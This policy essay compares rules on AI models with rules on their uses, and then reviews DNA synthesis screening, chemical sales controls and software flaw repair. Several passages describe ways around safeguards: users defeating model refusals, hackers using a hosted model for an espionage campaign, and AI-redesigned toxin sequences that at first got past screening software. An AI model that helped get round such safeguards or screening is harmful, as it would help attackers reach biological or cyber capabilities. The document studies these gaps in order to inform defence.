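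Like equipment, design tools and models that write and run exploits are durable, have many lawful uses and carry out part of the task themselves. In cyber attacks, a model can even replace the skilled operator, so withholding it could remove most of a weak attacker's chance of success. A capable state group would lose less because it has its own operators.

Biology could move in the same direction. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed human experts on its tasks, which combine biology with software. An OpenAI model also wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA in a real laboratory. When a robot does the pipetting, a user needs less of the manual skill that held back the novices in 2025. Access to the robot, as well as to the model, would then be a control point.

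## Should rules apply to AI models or to their uses?

Model-level rules put duties on the developer, while application-level rules and defences against attacks apply further downstream. The two approaches make different assumptions about what a developer can know and how far a capability spreads once it exists.

### The case for rules on models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argues for rules on frontier models themselves. Its 24 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers. The paper excludes narrow tools, such as software that searches for toxic molecules, because their developers can foresee the harm and a more targeted law can cover such tools. Its case for regulating general models has four premises.

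Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A language model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills sometimes improve abruptly. Researchers have seen this with arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although others dispute the finding. Nobody can test a general model on every task, and its abilities also grow after release, when users train it on specialised data, connect it to other software or find better prompts, such as telling it to reason step by step. A law that covers only hospitals, banks and other critical sectors would therefore miss people outside those sectors who use a capability that nobody knew about, including criminals, who are much harder to regulate than hospitals.

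Misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but hostile users keep looking for ways around the refusals and sometimes find them. Developers also cannot guard against the misuse of capabilities they don't know their models have.

The capabilities of advanced AI models spread beyond their original developers. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could make one. Some developers publish their models' weights, thieves may steal others, and competitors commonly match a new result within one or two years. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. A regulator cannot recall a model once its weights are public, so any control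 has to apply before then.

Few firms can build frontier AI models. Anderljung and colleagues imply this through their cost figures but do not argue for it. The small number of firms matters because a regulator can watch a handful of developers more easily than millions of users.

Anderljung and colleagues conclude from these premises that governments need safety standards for frontier developers, reports that let regulators anticipate developments, and a way to enforce the standards. The strictest option they discuss is requiring a licence to release a model, or even to train one, because someone could steal a model before its release. They consider licensing justified only for the riskiest activities and warn that governments could do damage by locking in rules before anyone knows how to test models well.

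### The missing context

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, because the harm depends on context the model lacks. A phishing email may contain a reminder about a deadline and a request to open an attachment, as thousands of honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

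They apply the same reasoning to biology, where most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about bioengineering. Disinformation is an even harder case. According to research they cite, true but misleading posts on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A propagandist could therefore have a model that never writes anything false summarise real news stories, then add the misleading context by hand.

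Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, work equally well against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would still test models before release, to get early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to run the tests, because a developer has little reason to discover a misuse that it can't prevent.

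Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded the main point, that harmfulness may depend "almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development". Both sides therefore agree that developers lack this context, but they disagree about what follows from that.

The missing context makes rules hard to draft. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare general models with older systems built for one task, such as screening tenants or scoring loan applicants. Those older systems all help someone make a decision about a person, so one set of rules on fairness and explanation suits them all. A hiring tool, a coding assistant and a generator of children's stories may run on the same general model and share only technical properties such as size and training compute. These properties are easy to measure but are weak indicators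 of any particular harm, so rules based on them tend to be broad and shallow. Wang, Barocas and colleagues recommend regulating each use and the whole chain of events that leads to harm.

Regulating uses rather than models works for uses that somebody offers openly, such as hiring software. A person planning an attack doesn't register a product or file an impact assessment, so the law can reach only the parties the attacker has to deal with. It can put a duty on a laboratory supplier if the attacker needs one, but if the attacker needs only a model and a computer, the model's host may be the last party able to check anything before the target itself.

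### General purpose tools and concentrated power

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied directly to *Frontier AI Regulation* in the month it appeared. Jeremy Howard is an AI researcher and a supporter of open-source software. His argument starts close to that of Narayanan and Kapoor but ends with a different danger:

- Nobody can guarantee that a general purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm.
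- A law that demands such a guarantee for AI models can be satisfied only if the public never gets the models themselves, and instead gets a restricted service.
- The companies that run the service keep the full model, which is much more powerful than the service.
- If AI becomes extremely powerful, these companies gain an advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them.
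- Anyone who wants to compete then has to spend about $100 million on training a model, or steal one, so the law creates a race for the technology it was meant to contain.

Howard thinks a licensing system would make this worse, because established companies could influence the licensing board and the board would hold enormous power. He argues that if AI turns out to be less powerful than feared, ordinary liability for people who misuse it will be enough. He would instead regulate high-risk applications, secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and require disclosure when someone connects an AI system to critical infrastructure.

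He also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The same argument would apply to a chemical precursor, which harms nobody while it sits in a sealed drum. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare the plants that make such precursors, because a later control might come too late or miss the buyer. Even if an unused model is harmless, whether a government should act early depends on how good the later controls are.

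The worry about concentrated power is stronger, but it applies much more to licensing than to reporting. Requiring a licence to train models lets a public body decide who may compete, while requiring developers to test a model and report the results costs them money but leaves anyone free to build one. Howard's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer reporting to licensing, and to be suspicious when large companies ask for rules that only they can afford to follow.

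### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe, a lawyer and a lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, credits them with several important points but rejects the blanket claim in their title. He writes that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, and others at the level of the product or the setting in which people use it. In his view, choosing between them takes skill, and a general rule that excludes either doesn't help.

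Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first put non-consensual intimate images in the same category, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person pictured agreed. Developers can therefore only refuse to generate all such images, whether or not the person agreed. They consider that worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd.

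With that correction, a restriction is judged by the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which weighs the misuse it prevents against the legitimate use it blocks, rather than by whether the model has the context. Refusing every question about bioengineering would fail that test, but refusing a narrow set of detailed requests about making a dangerous virus more transmissible might pass. Few people have a good reason to make those requests, and most who do work at institutions that could get special access.

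*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of European law, gives a practical reason to build some safeguards into the model. If the developer stops the model from reproducing sensitive training data, the hundreds of companies that build on it don't each have to add their own safeguard. But the developer cannot foresee every risk that arises when one of those companies connects the model to particular tools. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know what they want a system for but may not know its weaknesses, so nobody fully understands both the system and how it will be used.

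Some of the four premises behind model-level rules are stronger than others. Models can have capabilities that surprise people, as the jump in exploit-writing ability with Claude Mythos Preview recently showed. This is still a good reason to test models, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want such tests. But a test result doesn't show whether it is best to restrict the model or to repair the software it can attack.

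There is good evidence that misuse is hard to prevent, but it supports both rules for models and rules for their uses. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude for a largely automated espionage campaign against about thirty targets. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, according to Nguyen in *Scaling Intelligence*. The hackers used a hosted model from a company that invests heavily in safeguards, so refusals and filters alone were not enough. The case supports testing models before release as much as it supports protecting the networks that such hackers attack.

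Participants in the debate now agree that capabilities spread, and this spread limits what a rule on models can achieve. Delaying a release by six months is valuable if defenders use the time, but it won't keep a capability from attackers permanently. The last premise, that few firms can build these models, is true only at the frontier. Howard objects that licensing would keep the number of such firms small by law.

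### Ten attackers among ten million users

The context argument rests partly on how rare attackers are. Suppose a hosted model has 10 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and a filter flags 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about ten attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct, even though this filter is far more accurate than most real ones are likely to be.

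Now suppose that all ten attackers have to buy a certain material, and that sellers receive 100,000 orders for it. A check with the same error rates as the filter flags about ten attackers and 100 innocent buyers, so one flag in eleven is correct. The check's flags are correct more often than the filter's only because attackers are more common among buyers (one in 10,000) than among users (one in a million).

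| Check | Attackers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on 10 million users | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Check on 100,000 orders, all ten attackers buy | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Same check, four of the ten buy | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Same check, none of them buys | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Two flags on the same account, errors independent | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Two flags, half of the innocent people trigger the filter every time | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

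The purchase check misses anyone who doesn't place an order. An attacker may steal the material or work somewhere that already stores it, and an attack on a computer network needs no material. If only four of ten attackers place an order, the check can't find the other six, however accurate it becomes. The filter on the model could still catch them if they use that model.

A filter that raises many false alarms can still be worth using, depending on what happens when it flags someone. If the model only declines to answer, it refuses about a thousand innocent requests for each attacker it stops. That is too many to prevent one phishing email, but may be well justified to hinder a mass killing. If the police visit everyone who is flagged, sending them to a thousand innocent people for each attacker is intolerable. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples, since Narayanan and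 Kapoor start with phishing and Anderljung and colleagues start with weapons.

A company can use an account's history to reduce false alarms, for example by acting only after two flags. If an innocent user's second flag is as unlikely as the first, false alarms drop from 10,000 to ten, and the filter still catches nearly all the attackers. But the same innocent users tend to be flagged repeatedly. A virologist who triggers the filter on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday, because the subject of the work is the same. If half of the wrongly flagged users are like this, about 5,000 remain after the second flag, and requiring a third or fourth flag would not remove them.

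An account's history therefore helps most when it adds a different kind of information. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst can read hundreds of requests from one account together, and can use an attack that has already happened as evidence of the user's intent. The virologist's requests will fit a research project and an employer, while an attacker's may combine questions about a pathogen with questions about avoiding attention. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expect investigating requests later to be much easier than refusing them in real time, and they propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

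Evidence from a completed attack is useful against propagandists and fraudsters, who act repeatedly, but it comes too late to stop someone who plans a single mass attack. Preparing such an attack takes time, so the model's host may have a long record of the person's use to examine before the attack. The host has no such record for people who run a model on their own computers.

### When a weak downstream rule lowers safety

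Rules on uses also change what model developers do, even when the rules don't mention developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of two companies. One, the generalist, trains a general purpose AI model, and the other, the specialist, adapts it into a product. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The generalist raises it first, and the specialist can then raise it further.

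Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The finished product earns revenue equal to its level of safety. If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. This happens when each has added 0.25, which gives the product a safety level of 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

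Suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the market already delivers. The generalist knows that the specialist must now reach 0.49 to sell anything. If the generalist adds nothing, the specialist has to do all the work at a cost of 0.49², or about 0.240. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a small profit and complies. The generalist collects 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than its old profit of 0.1875, so it adds nothing and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

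| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| At least 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| At least 0.5 from the generalist and 1.0 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The drop in safety can be larger. With these numbers, a generalist that adds nothing earns half the minimum that the specialist has to meet. Those earnings exceed 0.1875 once the minimum is above 0.375, so a minimum just above 0.375 cuts safety by about a quarter. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a minimum of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety because the specialist has to reach it.

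In the paper's own example, the companies renegotiate their shares after the regulator announces the rule. Safety again ends at 0.49, and the generalist takes about 88% of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of the game with one kind of safety, squared costs and shared revenue, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire. They also simulate 49,686 games in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and find the same effect when the minimum is just below the unregulated level.

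Rules on both companies work much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and both make more money than before. The companies could not have achieved this through a promise, because the specialist would gain by cutting its investment at the last moment. Regulation makes the promise enforceable, which may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

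The result depends on assumptions that fit some harms better than others. It requires customers who will pay for safety, as a hospital might for accurate medical advice. Customers may pay nothing for safeguards that protect strangers from an attack. Neither company would then invest in those safeguards without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce their investment. The game also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out, and that both always obey the law. It leaves out hostile users, who could bypass the specialist and use the original model in an attack.

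The paper therefore doesn't show that rules on uses make attacks more likely, but it does give a reason not to exempt developers when both they and their customers can reduce a risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of accident law. If several parties can each make an accident less likely, a rule that exempts one of them from all liability encourages it to spend too little on prevention. At present, the person who approves an AI system's last step may be liable for an error, while the designer of the component that caused it is not.

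### Positions in 2026

Recent American proposals combine both kinds of rule. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from specifically regulating model development but let them regulate how people deploy and use models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. DLA Piper's *US Federal* reports that, at the federal level, frontier developers would have to file reports and undergo audits by outside firms. Trahan wrote that she came to support the bill because of Mythos's cyber capabilities, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports.

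The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports a similar division, with frontier laws covering only models that create exceptional risks and separate laws covering harms from deployment. In Britain, sector regulators oversee AI at the point of use. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, says this works well for some issues but wants the government to also require tests before a model is released. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rely less on both kinds of rule and regulate the companies instead.

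Some investors still reject rules on development altogether. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, argues that large companies can hire lawyers and engineers to deal with complicated rules on models, while small companies cannot. The firm has a financial interest because it backs AI start-ups, but the burden on small developers is real. A cost threshold like the one in California's vetoed bill can remove much of that burden.

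Narayanan and Kapoor still mainly trust defences outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their main answer to catastrophic risks was resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of their view of the economy but not their view of the risks. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell.

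In reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) warns that restrictions meant to keep an AI capability out of reach would have to keep growing. Nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government would soon have to restrict open models, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps the publication of research. Even then, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could make the restrictions ineffective.

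However, they distinguish less sharply between rules for models and rules for uses than they did in 2024. They accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also expect a period in which AI-assisted attacks pose a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids. Their position is now fairly close to that of Anderljung and colleagues, who had said from the start that governments should also strengthen defences outside the model. The remaining disagreement is mostly about licences, lasting restrictions and what governments should prioritise.

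Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience, the approach they prefer, has a poor record in practice. It needs new laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government has been slow to provide them. Issuing an order to a few AI companies is much easier, but a few months' delay protects a hospital only if someone pays to repair its computers in the meantime.

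## Which checks outside the model can stop an attack?

Once a model has helped someone plan an attack, the remaining controls depend on what that person still has to obtain or break into. Making a virus may require ordering DNA, making a poison requires chemicals, and getting into a computer network often requires an unpatched flaw. Of these three, rules are changing fastest for DNA orders, where the seller can check both the product and the buyer.

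### From order to shipment

DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, chains of units called nucleotides. Synthesis companies can build these chains from sequences that customers send online. A scientist studying a protein can have the DNA that encodes it within days, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes. A malicious customer could use the same service to get part of a dangerous virus without handling the virus itself. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting, according to Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026).

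Companies that screen orders first use software to compare each requested sequence with a database of known sequences. If the closest match is a sequence of concern, meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order. Otherwise the order can go ahead. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this as a rule-out test, since its purpose is to confirm that an order poses no risk. In practice, the test can rule out only known sequences of concern and their close variants. It also raises false alarms, because dangerous organisms also have harmless genes.

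As with the chemical schedules, someone has to draw up the list. Government lists are not organised by sequence, so the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, set out to curate a shared database of sequences. A spin-off took on the work in 2025.

The second check is on the buyer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares an international standard with British, American and industry rules and finds that they largely agree. The supplier verifies every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier also checks that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it. A virologist who orders part of a regulated virus therefore has more to explain than a student who orders a harmless gene, and the supplier can save its slowest checks for a small share of orders. The supplier also knows the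 customer's name, address and exact product, which a model's developer often doesn't.

### Who has to screen

Screening was voluntary for most of its history. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. By then the large suppliers commonly screened, according to Mehta and Hopkins, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes adoption as still limited and cost as a major barrier.

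On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sets out its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

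- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

Under the old framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
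|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | National policy, November 2026 | Guidance, October 2024 | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 |
| Status | In full force from October 2027 | Voluntary | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| Who is covered | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and through them their suppliers | All suppliers and users | All businesses that make or sell nucleic acids in the EU |
| Penalty | Loss of funding, and up to five years without access to more | None | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |

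The British guidance is detailed, even though nobody enforces it. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify identity for every order and ask customers to update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

The American policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. An attacker would probably not have federal funding either. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

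The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier. The industry largely agrees. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Under a mandate, companies that already screen would no longer have to compete with cheaper rivals that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could favour large companies over small ones, which find compliance harder.

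American buyers make 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Domestic screening rules would also bind foreign companies selling to them, so Mehta and Hopkins think such rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate fits a law covering the whole American market better than a policy tied to federal funding. China has no national rule, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and say they screen.

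Partial coverage helps only if attackers don't know where the gaps are. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies should screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% screen and 90% of those pass the tests. An attacker who picked a company at random would then face a working check 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), but one who knew which companies to avoid would face none. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. That aim conflicts with the American plan for a public list of certified suppliers, described in CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest buyers need the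 list to comply, but it also shows attackers which suppliers have no certificate.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder whether AI could rewrite a known toxin so that screening software would no longer recognise it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function depends heavily on that shape. Different chains can fold into similar shapes, so software that compares amino acid sequences might miss a protein that is shaped like a known toxin but has a different sequence.

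Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested this with DNA suppliers and makers of screening software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025) reports that thousands of redesigned sequences got through undetected at first. A preprint of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), reports that only some of the tools could not reliably detect the redesigns. After the makers updated their software, the tools flagged an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to still work.

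The researchers used computer predictions to judge which proteins would still work, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would be dangerous. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and differs enough to get past the updated software.

A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested the repaired software on short pieces of 5,505 sequences. Two of the four tools robustly detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the minimum length in the new American policy, and updated versions of the other two improved. But the researchers had chosen redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools already flagged at full length, so the results are less informative about redesigns that the tools miss altogether.

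On sequences of 50 nucleotides, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that got 75% of each right would score 0.5, and one that got 90% right would score 0.8. A company's choice of software therefore substantially affects how accurately it can tell dangerous sequences from harmless ones.

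If future design tools can make working proteins that barely resemble any known one, comparing sequences will stop being useful. The alternative is software that predicts what a sequence does, but no such tool is ready for daily use. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that Google DeepMind is trying another approach with a prototype called SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without making them work less well. A DNA supplier could use the mark to learn where a design came from. But a missing mark would prove nothing, because an attacker could use a design tool that doesn't add one.

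### Benchtop machines and contract laboratories

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The new American policy moves the check into the machine, which may run a job only if verified screening software has authorised it. NIST has to verify the conditions for any limited offline use.

This rule applies only to new machines, and many older ones are already in use, according to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, cited in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and screening orders doesn't cover those methods.

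Contract laboratories do experiments for paying clients, so they could supply the manual skill that most novices in the 2025 laboratory trial lacked. When a reputable laboratory orders DNA for a client, the supplier may verify the laboratory but learn nothing about the client. Contract research and manufacturing companies are already among the main buyers of synthetic DNA.

Staff at a contract laboratory see much more of a project than the DNA supplier does, and an experienced scientist may notice that it makes no sense for its stated purpose. An automated laboratory that takes orders online loses this advantage unless someone reviews the projects. The American policy places duties on suppliers, machine makers and recipients of federal funding, so a contract laboratory with only private clients has no duty under it to vet them. Laboratories could check clients' identity and legitimacy as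 DNA suppliers do, probably at modest cost, since they already negotiate each project with the client.

### Chemical sales to a buyer with an AI adviser

There is little direct evidence on whether chemical suppliers' checks would stop a buyer with an AI adviser. That probably depends on what a check relies on. The EU's explosives rules direct sellers to watch for customers who can't explain what a product is for. A model can help a customer prepare a plausible explanation, but it can't give them a valid licence or a real business that uses the chemical in the quantity ordered.

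Suppose, with invented figures, that a seller's questions stop 50% of unadvised attackers but only 10% of advised ones, and that a licence check stops 90% of both. With questions alone, advice cuts the share of attackers the seller stops from 50% to 10%. With both checks, if they work independently, the share falls only from 95% to 91%. Sellers should also confirm a licence with the authority that issued it, since AI makes convincing forgeries easier to produce.

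A model's advice can also weaken the lists by helping a buyer find a route that no list covers. The OPCW's advisers want to use AI to find such gaps first. The sale of an unlisted chemical may not require a licence, so the only check left would be the seller's suspicion, which is also the check that advice weakens most.

### Software repair

An attack on a computer network may involve no purchase that a seller could refuse, so the downstream control is to fix flaws in the software. Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and release a fix. An attacker can still use the flaw against anyone who runs the software and has not installed the fix.

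AI has greatly sped up the discovery of software flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that security researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled, to roughly 1,400 so far in 2026. That number may rise, since attackers can still exploit recently recorded flaws. If maintainers could tell in advance which flaws attackers would use, they would have to rush only about 14 fixes in every thousand.

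Large companies with paid security staff are best placed to keep up. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

Many other programs depend on small teams or volunteers. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found. VulnCheck's critical review of the ledger, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4% of these 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed. Some of the others may be minor or recent, or maintainers may have fixed them without anyone updating the ledger. Even so, the backlog suggests that better tools for finding flaws do little for safety unless someone also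 pays for repairs.

In October 2026, website owners urgently had to patch two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers reported the flaws after auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* recounts. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK knew of no mass attacks.

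Five days is a short test, and undetected break-ins may be discovered later. PHP also had advantages that much other software lacks. The researchers reported the flaws instead of selling them, one team could release a fix for everyone, and the publicity probably led website owners to install it. If the manufacturer of an old hospital device has gone out of business, there is no team to write a fix, so the owner can only disconnect or replace the device.

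To encourage reporting, the White House's AI task force recommends at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Companies that fear penalties may then report sooner. But leniency does not add maintainers, and it could reduce the pressure to repair flaws on time unless companies must show progress in return.

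### What each check costs

The three domains differ in whether an attacker has to get something physical from another person.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Computer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical checkpoint | Often an order of DNA or the use of a synthesiser | Usually a purchase of materials | Usually none |
| Who can stop the attack | DNA suppliers, machine makers, contract laboratories | Sellers and licensing authorities | Software maintainers and network operators |
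| Main gaps | Suppliers that don't screen, older machines, other sources of genetic material | Unlisted chemicals, theft, a convincing cover story | Unknown flaws and fixes that nobody has installed |
| Main costs | Checks, delays and stored customer data | Paperwork and fewer products for consumers | Repair work and interrupted services |

For DNA, the direct cost of checking a customer can be small. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites £0.95 per gene-length order for checking a customer's legitimacy. Small companies can also use free screening software from the non-profit IBBIS, according to *Closing the implementation gap*. But Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who supports the American policy, expects it to create a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Eight years of records would help investigators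 trace an attack, but a thief who stole them would learn which company is working on what.

Every honest buyer loses some time or privacy at a physical checkpoint. Repairing security flaws affects honest users much less, because hardly anyone needs a flaw for legitimate work. It therefore does unusually well on the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Its main drawback is the work involved, much of which falls on maintainers who earn nothing from the AI models that find the flaws.

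### Attackers who use no AI

A DNA check or a repaired flaw can stop an attacker whether or not AI was involved, so money spent on these defences is not wasted even if AI turns out to add little to the danger. Gronvall calls for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

However, AI can weaken these checks, as the redesigned proteins did until the software makers updated their tools. It can also increase the number of people who get far enough to test them. If ten capable attackers face a check that stops 90% of them, one gets through. If AI raises their number to fifty, five get through the same check.

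Each defence covers only one kind of attack, so a government that relies on downstream checks also has to maintain many of them and fund them steadily, even in years without an attack. A future administration can revise the American screening policy, and NIST's duties under it depend on available funding.

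## Can AI models be listed the way chemicals are?

A government can put a chemical on a legal list because the chemical has a fixed identity. Sarin has the same structure and toxicity whoever makes it, so an inspector who identifies it in a sample knows which rules apply.

An AI model has no fixed identity comparable to a chemical's structure. The closest equivalent is its weights, a file of billions or trillions of numbers, which any further training changes. A law that listed a model by its exact weights would stop covering it after the next small update. Chemists can also define a family of nerve agents by their shared structure, but nobody can determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights. Those abilities depend partly on the software connected to the model and on how long it can work on a question.

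Legislators therefore need a trigger that developers can measure and that roughly tracks danger. The main candidates are training compute, training cost, tests of dangerous capabilities, the type of training data and the size of the developer. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, contains sensible criteria for choosing among them. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

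| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Partly, from the number of chips and how long they ran | Small models with strong abilities |
| Training cost | Roughly | Partly, from accounts and market prices | Abilities that have become cheap |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, if they can use the model | Abilities that nobody tested |
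| Type of training data | Yes | Only with access to the data | General models that learn the same skills |
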